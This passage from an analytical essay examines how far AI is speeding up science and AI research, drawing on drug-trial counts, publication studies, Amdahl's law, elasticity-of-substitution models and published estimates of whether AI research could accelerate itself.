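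One good trial is also weak evidence that AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the results up to then. In phase I, which mostly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. With only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The pattern would fit if AI had become good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but no better than people at working out what causes a disease, which is much harder to check without experiments.

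By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug whose molecule was designed by AI. The closest was perhaps zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. Takeda reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in phase III, the last stage before an application for approval. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, because its discovery relied heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind to a protein, with machine learning in a supporting role. That reliance makes it more relevant to the argument about simulation engineering, because cheaper simulation may have led to a real product.

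| Project | What AI proposed | What experiments have confirmed | Approved by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotics | More than 36 million designs | 7 of 24 compounds active, 2 effective in mice | No |
| MatterGen | A crystal with a requested stiffness | One compound made, possibly already known | Does not apply |
| Rentosertib | A target protein and a molecule | Acceptable safety and a possible benefit in 71 patients | No |
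| Zasocitinib | A molecule, mainly through physics simulation | Benefit in phase III trials | No |

### What publication records show

Another approach is to look at what scientists publish rather than at individual discoveries. The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.8 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

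The study by Hao and colleagues does not show that AI triples a scientist's output, because ambitious scientists in large, well-funded groups are more likely to take up new methods and would have published more anyway. The Anthropic trial with social scientists also showed this kind of self-selection. The Hao study also covers decades and many kinds of machine learning, so it is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

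Hao and colleagues also examined science as a whole, mapping papers by their content. The AI-assisted papers covered 4.6% less ground, and the scientists who worked on them engaged with each other 22% less. They attribute this to AI drawing researchers towards topics with plenty of data, where it works best, and away from questions with little data.

A narrowing of 4.6% is small, and if AI really does help each scientist produce more results, the gain could easily outweigh it. But it is what we would expect if the jagged frontier argument is right. If AI speeds up only some kinds of work, researchers have a reason to move to them. Output in the fields AI suits could then rise partly because researchers have left other fields, and science as a whole would gain less than the figures for the faster fields suggest.

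Language models have affected the number of papers more directly. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI writing in about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Scientists who seemed to have started using a language model posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which carries mostly physics, mathematics and computer science. On bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology, the increase was more than 50%.

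Chatbots can't have sped up biologists' experiments that much, so most of the increase probably comes from faster writing. The study supports this. Polished, complex prose used to be a sign of a good paper, but among the AI-assisted papers it was associated with a lower chance of journal publication. The study also found some evidence against narrowing, because AI search tools led people to newer and more varied literature.

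More output also means more checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. Of those who work faster with AI, 46% spend over a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

### How well the contrast fits the argument

AI has sped up mathematics dramatically. In the laboratory sciences, it has produced many proposals and some confirmed results, but no approved drug by the end of 2025. This is roughly what we would expect if AI helps most where results are easy to check, but there are two reasons to be careful with the comparison.

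Easy checks don't guarantee acceleration. The August survey of discovery rates found a sharp rise in the number of security flaws found in software, which are easy to check at a desk. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026, and for the encryption program OpenSSL the number rose from 6 to 39. Yet the same survey found no clear acceleration in seven kinds of optimisation where a computer can score every attempt. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at its old pace of about 50 rating points a year. The survey suggests that people may have spent more money on finding security flaws, or that AI companies keep their best optimisations secret.

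Matrix multiplication was one of the seven. Two months after the survey reported no sign of acceleration there, OpenAI's model made the largest advance in decades. So AI may have been about to speed up some of the fields that were slow in August, and a ranking of fields at any one moment should probably not carry much weight.

The survey also points out that single-number measures of progress mostly exist where results are easy to validate. Nobody keeps a list of the 100 most important open questions in cell biology and the dates they were answered. If AI had made cell biologists 30% more productive this year, no existing count would clearly show it, whereas much smaller changes are visible in mathematics. Some of the apparent difference between the fields may therefore come from how they record progress.

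Clinical results also need careful interpretation because they arrive years after the AI work behind them. Insilico named its lung drug as a candidate in early 2021 and published the results of the 71-patient trial in June 2025. The approvals and trial results of 2025 therefore reflect the AI of about 2020, which could not have proved any of the theorems above. If GPT-6.2 Astra designed an equally good molecule today and it went through the same steps at the same speed, the comparable trial result would appear in about 2031. The number of compounds that work in animals each year would be an earlier sign of progress, but the number of compounds proposed would hardly be a sign at all.

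## How unautomated steps limit the speed of a whole field

Insilico took about 18 months to find its lung drug, then more than four years to publish the results of its trial in 71 patients. If AI had designed the molecule overnight, the whole process would have been only about a quarter shorter. Premise 3, that speed on some tasks raises the output of a whole field, depends on how much of the field's work is like those four years, which faster design would not have shortened.

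### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for this problem. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Suppose a job takes time T, and a share p of that time goes to steps that become k times faster. The other steps still take (1 − p)T and the faster ones now take pT/k, so

speed-up = old time / new time = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

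However large k becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p).

Here is the law applied to an invented simulation project of 40 hours.

| Step | Hours today | Set-up 10 times faster | Solver also 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up (geometry, mesh, settings) | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Solver run | 8 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Checking, deciding and reporting | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 14.08 |
| Gain | | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |

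Set-up takes half the time, so speeding up that step alone can at most double the project's speed. If set-up and solving both became instant, the project would be only 3.3 times as fast, because checking, deciding and reporting would still take 12 hours, or 30% of the original time. AI's work needed more checking in several of the scientific software projects. If that happened here and the 12 hours grew to 18, the speedup would fall from 2.8 times to 2.

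The law gives the time one project takes, but a field's output also depends on what people do while they wait. The solver runs unattended, so the engineer works only 32 of the 40 hours, and faster set-up cuts those to 14. An engineer who starts the next project during the solver run could therefore finish about 2.3 times as many projects in a year. But if every project also needs a day in a wind tunnel that is already fully booked, the company will validate only as many designs as before.

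### When people and methods adapt

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of every step. In practice, a team can change the mix, for example by running more simulations and fewer tunnel tests. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is 0, extra simulations can't make up for missing tests, so a team with ten finished simulations and two tunnel tests has two validated designs. If it is 1 or above, enough simulations can make up for almost any shortage of tests.

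Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out what happens between 0 and 1. His model is about AI research, but the same mathematics applies to any field made up of many tasks that all matter equally. If r is the amount of work done on a task and s is the elasticity of substitution, total output is

R = (average of r^((s − 1)/s))^(s/(s − 1))

The most that a field can produce follows in three steps:

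1. When s is below 1, the exponent (s − 1)/s is negative, and a negative power turns a huge number into almost nothing. Tasks on which AI does practically unlimited work therefore drop out of the average and stop holding the field back.
2. If AI does a share a of the tasks and everyone moves to the rest, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − a) times as many people as before.
3. Putting that staffing into the formula, and counting output before AI as 1, gives a ceiling of

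(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

With 80% of the tasks automated, the ceiling is 5 when s is 0, as in Amdahl's law, and about 62 when s is 0.61. If people stay in their old jobs, the exponent becomes −s/(1 − s), and the table shows the ceiling for this case too.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if people move to the remaining tasks | Ceiling if they stay where they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 1 (no gain) |
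| 0.3 | 10 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 0.61 | 62 times | 12 times |
| 0.83 | about 13,000 times | about 2,600 times |

A small change in the elasticity has a large effect because the elasticity is in the exponent. Two people who agree on everything AI can do could still disagree by a factor of 1,300 about how much a field could gain, if one puts the elasticity at 0.3 and the other at 0.83.

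The disagreement matters less in the near term, though. The ceilings assume that AI's work is practically unlimited. If AI instead supplies ten times as much work as the human staff, still on 80% of the tasks, output rises by a factor of 5 if s is 0 and 9.9 if s is 0.61, by Tadepalli's formula. With a hundred times as much AI work, the factors are 5 and about 32. So for the first few years of a field's speed-up, the share of tasks that AI can do may matter more than the elasticity.

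The ceiling applies to a single jump to a higher rate of output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calls this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which is permanent or at least long-lasting. A single jump is enough for AI to speed up a narrow field.

### The evidence on the elasticity

Tadepalli writes that no estimate of this elasticity exists for AI and human researchers. Economic models of AI mostly use values between 0.5 and 0.67, taken from studies of how well machines and buildings replace labour across whole economies. The 0.61 comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, with a range of 0.17 to 0.83. For the United States, *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87.

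Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for the elasticity in the ceiling formula. They argue that the economy-wide estimates are too high for this purpose because they also include the effect of companies switching whole tasks from people to machines, while the formula holds the set of automated tasks fixed.

They also look at the share of American business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computing power has become vastly more plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have used so much more of it that its share would have risen. The falling share is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1 for the economy as a whole. It is much weaker evidence that the elasticity is 0.3, and it provides little evidence on whether a simulation can replace a tunnel test.

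The closest study of research itself is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and asked how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Counting all research computing, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean no ceiling. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they allowed for the growing size of the models researchers need to experiment on. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

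Both results come from the same 27 yearly observations, so the study mainly shows that two reasonable methods can give very different results. Computing became much cheaper, and the companies seem to have replaced labour with it, but the cost of a single full-scale experiment rose even faster than the cost of staff. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research used a third as much computing as training at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They measured how well computing for experiments and training replaces people, not how well AI researchers replace human ones.

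A single company might get a better estimate by applying the method to its own records. Suppose simulations became ten times cheaper relative to tunnel tests, and a car maker responded by running four times as many simulations per test. The elasticity would be log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6. If the car maker ran only twice as many, the elasticity would be about 0.3. The company would have to allow for other changes over the same period, such as new safety rules, but it would be measuring the substitution it cares about.

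### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, because even infinite output on some tasks then leaves total output finite. The scarcest task matters most. In a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example familiar to simulation engineers. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

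In their model, automating part of the economy raises GDP only modestly, even if AI does the automated work with infinite productivity. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If AI did all of that work, GDP would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with their preferred value of 0.3. If AI did half of everything that people are paid for, which is about a third of the economy, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3.

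These calculations assume that the remaining jobs keep the same workers and gain none from the automated ones, so they resemble the right-hand column of the table above. They also cover the whole economy, in which any single field is small. In a field where AI could take over half the work, the same formula with an elasticity of 0.3 multiplies output by 1.3 if people stay where they are and by 2.7 if they move. That would be far from an explosion but a large change for simulation engineering. Weak links are therefore a much stronger objection to the idea that AI coding will transform the economy by itself than to the idea that it will speed up a few technical fields.

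Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. By this estimate, most of the growth came from giving machines more kinds of work. The exact figure is uncertain because they measured the spread of automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure falls to 57%. Still, if they are roughly right, a better mesh-writing agent will soon be worth less to a car maker than a mediocre agent that can do something new, such as noticing that a drag figure looks wrong.

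Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reaches a similar result for individual research fields. He finds that a small improvement in machines speeds up progress only in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines, from microscopes to AI, account for 20% of a laboratory's budget, making them 1% more productive speeds up its research by about 0.2%. As they improve further, their share of the budget falls and each improvement helps less. The remedy is again to automate more tasks, which raises that share. His model has the advantage that a field could measure its main inputs: which tasks AI performs, how well it performs them, and how much the remaining tasks slow research.

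The remaining steps may be limited by computing power or data rather than human labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as possible bottlenecks in AI research.

### Slow institutions

Some delays have little to do with how hard the work is. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. AI can write the grant application in an afternoon, but the committee won't meet any sooner. If every applicant uses AI this way, the committee will have more to read. Mollick notes in *The Shape of AI* that American regulators also require people to review each application for a new medicine.

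In *AI as Normal Technology*, written with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan argues that the outside world limits the speed of AI. In his conversation with Cotra, he adds that organisations use AI for less than it can do, and that its effects outside AI companies will be gradual whatever happens inside them. He thinks of a job as a bundle of tasks. When AI takes over some of them, the job soon shifts towards the ones it can't do yet. He expects AI to transform the economy over decades, and compares it to the internet, which almost every company now needs to compete.

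Cotra replies that they are asking different questions. AI may well take a long time to reach the last job, because the most cautious users in medicine, law and other regulated work will delay it. She is asking where the first dramatic effects will appear, and she worries most about AI companies using AI on their own research and about harmful uses that ignore regulation. Her distinction also supports the jagged frontier argument, which needs only some fields to be free of slow institutions. For example, mathematicians don't need a licence to prove theorems, and a car maker can change its meshing software without asking a regulator.

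Institutions are probably the most serious obstacle to premise 3 in medicine, but a weaker one in engineering. For a car maker, the delays are more likely to be internal, such as a wind tunnel schedule fixed a year ahead or a rule that two senior engineers must sign off on every result. Once a company notices such schedules and rules, it can change them much more easily than a country can change its drug laws.

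### How slow steps give way

If AI takes over the meshing, the engineers who used to do it can help with whatever is holding the project up. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model this by multiplying the qualities of all the tasks together, so one bad step can ruin the product. (The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.) Suppose a simulation has five steps and an engineer has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all five right is 59%. If AI takes over three steps at the same 90%, and the engineer uses the spare time to raise the other two to 99%, the chance rises to 71%. The result improves even though AI is no better than the engineer at anything, because the engineer has more time for each of the two steps left.

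People can't always move so easily. A meshing specialist may need months of training before being useful in a wind tunnel, and extra staff don't help if the tunnel is fully booked. *GATE* models both free movement and no movement. It uses free movement by default, but warns that this may give a relatively aggressive estimate of how fast AI will affect the economy. In the table, with 80% of tasks automated, the ceiling is five times as high when people can move freely as when they can't move at all, whatever the elasticity.

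Companies can also redesign the process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as one chain. This makes the gains from better AI uneven. For example, an agent might be able to clean up the geometry and write the solver settings, but not build the mesh in between. An engineer must then check the geometry, build the mesh and hand it back. If a modest improvement makes the agent good enough at meshing, all three steps join into one chain, which removes both handovers and leaves the engineer to check only the final output.

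Speeding up one step helps more once the other steps are faster. In the invented 40-hour project, halving the 12 hours of checking, deciding and reporting before any other improvement would have made the project 1.2 times as fast. After set-up and solving have sped up, the same change cuts the project from 14.08 hours to 8.08, making it 1.7 times as fast. Together, the three improvements make the project almost five times as fast as it was originally.

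Mollick describes this pattern with a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. Hughes used "reverse salient" to mean a technical or social problem that holds back a whole system while everything around it advances. Once somebody solves the problem, the system can advance quickly. Mollick gives the example of presentations. For over a year, AI had been able to read a pile of documents and work out what belonged on each slide, but it had to build the slides by writing code, and they looked dull. In late 2025, Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model good enough to draw each slide as a picture, including the text. AI gained the ability to make attractive presentations almost immediately, because it could already work out the content. Users still couldn't edit the pictures, but this was a smaller obstacle.

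Mollick advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. That is sensible, but the last bottleneck is much harder to identify before it is gone than afterward.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses the same idea to criticize Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to aim their inventions at their bottlenecks. The model also assigns each task to either a machine or a person, but AI can speed up human steps too, for example by helping an engineer check results faster. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. His first point fits what happened in mathematics. It fits less well where someone else controls the slow step, such as a grant committee that an AI company can't pay to work faster.

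### From finding flaws to fixing them

The limiting step in defending software has already shifted from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Finding a serious flaw in a well-tested program used to take an expert a lot of patient work. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity flaws in important software within the first weeks of an effort called Project Glasswing.

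Suppose, as a rough guess, that each flaw takes half a working day to confirm and repair. Ten thousand flaws would then take one person 5,000 working days, or more than 20 years. Many people share that work, but some widely used programs have only a handful of volunteer maintainers. Users are no safer until they install a fix, and they may be less safe than before if an attacker's AI finds the same flaw.

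Security can still improve when the slow step moves like this. If the people who write fixes had time to spare, they can now use it, and they can fix the most dangerous flaws first instead of whichever ones turned up. Output rises until it reaches the limit of the new slow step. The gain is much smaller than the increase in flaws found, so counting discoveries greatly overstates it.

Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, much as Chen and Stratton found in the firms they studied. GitHub also came under strain, as code submissions rose from about a billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. To ease the review bottleneck, Anthropic has another copy of Claude check every proposed change for defects before it joins the main code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third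 of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The reviewer helps human reviewers but misses too many bugs to replace them yet.

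## Whether faster AI research would soon produce general AI

The main objection to premise 4 is that AI good enough to transform programming and mathematics should speed up AI research too. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments on computers and analysing the results, and AI already does much of this well. Better AI would then arrive quickly and its weak areas would disappear, so the period in which AI speeds up only some fields would be short.

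Faster AI research would soon produce general AI only if better AI kept speeding up research even as the easiest ideas ran out. The improvements would also have to reach work that AI does badly now, such as noticing that a simulation's drag figure looks wrong.

### What the AI companies report

By May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share of lines is weak evidence of how fast research is moving. If people still took as long to decide what to build and to check the result, Claude could write every line without speeding up AI progress.

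In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to their output without AI. The median answer was about four times as much with the model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out Cadillac tasks. The answers are still people's own estimates, like the ones that proved wrong in METR's first trial, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if each person's output did rise fourfold, AI progress wouldn't be four times as fast if the company's chips couldn't run four times as many experiments.

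Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same code for training a small AI model as much as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code for Anthropic's largest training runs, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its own models 52 times as fast. The test also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it is the kind of task on which AI should do best.

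A research project from April is closer to real science. Anthropic tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored each method by how much it closed the gap between poor supervision and training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but they had roughly ten times as many working hours as the researchers. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic concludes that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals.

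OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses different measures, including the agent-workday, which is eight hours of an agent's running time. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure includes time agents spent on dead ends. If agents became twice as fast, the same work would take half as many agent-workdays, so the figure would fall even though research had improved.

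OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't measure how much human time the interventions took, because correcting an agent with one sentence and redesigning its experiment both count as an intervention. The analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine.

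High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That fits Anthropic's view that people still choose the goals, although deciding what to research next may take a few lines of text while the code takes thousands. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than a year earlier. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

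Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest better measures. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how they divide computing between uses, and what share of research spending goes on computing and equipment instead of people. They point out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and don't test whether AI can come up with research ideas and choose between them. If researchers at an AI company still spent half their time choosing experiments a year from now, outsiders would learn more about the bottleneck from that than from another rise in the share of code that AI writes.

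### How research could speed itself up

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI can already do every task in AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so only the software improves. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress under these conditions, with no growth in the number of human researchers.

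In the simplest example, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. When there are enough new papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, and later ones take more because the easy ideas have already been found.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, rising 1.5 times | Months | Papers needed, rising 3 times | Months |
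|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |

Ideas get harder to find whether progress accelerates or slows. Progress accelerates when the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce, and slows otherwise. If the acceleration never stopped, it would produce infinitely many doublings within eight months, but some physical limit would stop it first.

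Eth and Davidson sum this up in one number, r, which says how many times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. At r = 3 that is 0.63, so doublings quickly get shorter. At r = 0.7 it is 1.35, so they get longer. At exactly 1 they all take the same time.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort has grown. For image recognition, r is about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of algorithm range from 0.8 to about 4. They estimate 1 to 4 for AI software, because efficiency measures miss some improvements. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments and the researchers in this scenario would not. They put the chance of an explosion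 at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and people don't decide to prevent it.

The starting point matters for premise 4 because AI that could replace every remote worker in AI research would already be close to general AI on many definitions. Most of the uneven period would therefore be over before this explosion began. Whether the loop could end that period early depends on what happens while AI can do only part of the research.

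### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli models this partial stage. In his model, AI's capability is the share of AI research tasks it can do, and its efficiency is the research output it gets from each unit of computing. Doing the same task better counts as greater efficiency, because he treats better work as equivalent to more work.

Improvements in AI efficiency and capability don't help for long without each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but a fixed number of chips runs the same number of AI workers, so fewer are available for each task.

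The conditions for an explosion follow in four steps:

1. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the amount of research done. Technology grows at the rate δ × R^λ / A^β. The δ is a constant. The λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero, because ideas get harder to find.
2. For growth to keep speeding up, R^λ has to rise faster than A^β.
3. With a fixed number of chips, the supply of AI labour rises only as fast as efficiency, which the model sets at A^η. In the long run, research can't grow faster than the labour available for it. So λη has to exceed β.
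4. The share of tasks left to people, 1 − a, shrinks as A^(−μ). The ceiling that these tasks put on research, (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s)), then rises as A^(μ/(1 − s)), where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. So λμ/(1 − s) has to exceed β as well.

Dividing both conditions by β gives two returns, and each of them must be greater than 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − s)β)

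Nobody can observe η or μ directly, but if technology and research effort both grew steadily in the past, each return equals a ratio of growth rates that people can estimate. For efficiency, the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the leading companies' staff grew by a factor of about 2.4. In continuous growth rates, the ratio is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, which is barely enough.

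The capability estimate is less direct because there is no public list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and uses METR's tasks to estimate how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work still left to people. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing, and gets capability returns of 3.45.

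This estimate of the returns is well above 1, but it depends on a fit to just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. It also treats length as the only source of difficulty. Choosing a research direction might take an experienced scientist one afternoon and still be beyond a model with a 40-hour horizon. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the returns drop to about 1.9. If the remaining work also shrinks at the slowest rate Tadepalli estimates, they fall to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

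METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the capability returns to about 4.1 if nothing else changed. The conclusion would not change, because whether progress accelerates depends on the lower of the two returns, and efficiency is already the lower one.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of his six inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations. Only the return to capability exceeded 1 in 37%, only the return to efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

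The 49% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and how he weighted his sources, and other reasonable choices would change it, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of an explosion. For example, his efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, one of which is about a tenth of the others. Leaving that one out and dividing its weight between the other two estimates of training efficiency would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.24. Tadepalli himself says the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. The draws are more useful for showing that efficiency progress is worth measuring, since an explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws where it was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

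Returns of 1.07 would also produce a very slow explosion. By Eth and Davidson's formula, each doubling would take 96% as long as the last, so if the first took six months, the tenth would still take four. In their example of a fizzle, returns are only 0.7, but the first doubling takes a month and software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. For a car maker wondering how long AI's weak areas will last, the initial speed could easily matter more than whether the acceleration sustains itself.

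### Why falling prices overstate efficiency

The price of AI is falling much faster than 2.5-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This may not settle the matter, but 13-fold annual growth in efficiency would mean efficiency returns of about 3.

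But the price a buyer pays depends on more than software. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing from chips, according to the research that Tadepalli uses. Companies can also lower prices by cutting their profit margins. In a software intelligence explosion, the chips are fixed, and lower margins don't give anyone more AI researchers.

The other large component is extra training. A company can train a small model for longer, often with a larger model as its teacher, until it performs as well as an older large model while being cheap to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much computing for training. That is well worth doing for a company with a billion users, but if the total amount of computing stays fixed, the chips for the extra training have to be taken from other uses.

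*The Price of Progress* (2025), the source of Tadepalli's main efficiency estimate, tries to separate the effect of better algorithms from other causes of efficiency gains. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it estimates that better algorithms contribute a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, based on a small number of open models over a short period. Epoch AI, using many benchmarks, estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. This estimate covers training models rather than running them, but needing less computing for training would also help AI research.

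The table converts each figure into efficiency returns by using the same growth in research staff.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of Tadepalli's four sources | 1.1 times | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, computing for training | 6 times | 2.1 |
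| Roodman and Bye, total price | 13 times | 3.0 |

The last row is too high for the reasons above. The first row is probably too low, because it counts only improvements that help models of every size equally, and most of the gains since 2012 came from methods that work better at large scale. The remaining range of about 1 to 2 favours an explosion slightly more than Tadepalli's baseline does. But the methods that work better at large scale also weaken the case for an explosion, because companies benefited from them by building larger and larger models, which would be harder with a fixed number of chips.

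The prices also come from a narrow set of tasks. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. None of them involves working out why a large training run has gone wrong, and the price of using AI for that could be falling much more slowly.

### Chips for experiments, and time for training

Tadepalli counts the computing needed to run the AI researchers but not the computing for their experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A company with a million excellent AI researchers could fill its chips with experiments in a morning, and most of the researchers would then have to wait to run theirs.

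Whitfill and Wu argue that an intelligence explosion is possible if research labour can easily substitute for computing power (an elasticity of substitution above 1) and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion happens only if software research gets easier as software improves. They find that implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. Their two estimates of the elasticity fall on opposite sides of 1, so the estimates don't settle the question.

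A large speed-up is possible even if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is below 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the standard formula implies that unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast at an elasticity of about 0.83. If labour and computing have equal weight in the formula, the maximum speed-up falls to about 3 times at an elasticity of 0.61, and to 1.35 times at 0.3.

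These limits strongly affect how long the uneven period lasts. In the earlier example, where two fields had a hundredfold gap in time horizons, the weaker field needed two years to reach the stronger one's present level. If software accounts for 46% of progress and software progress becomes 3 times as fast, reaching that level takes about a year. If it becomes 30 times as fast, reaching that level takes less than two months. Even if a bottleneck prevents an explosion, the car maker might therefore not have much time.

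Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of chips. AI researchers could find mistakes in an experiment before running it, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, or work on prompts and tools that take little computing power to test. They could also learn more from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment should also need less computing power.

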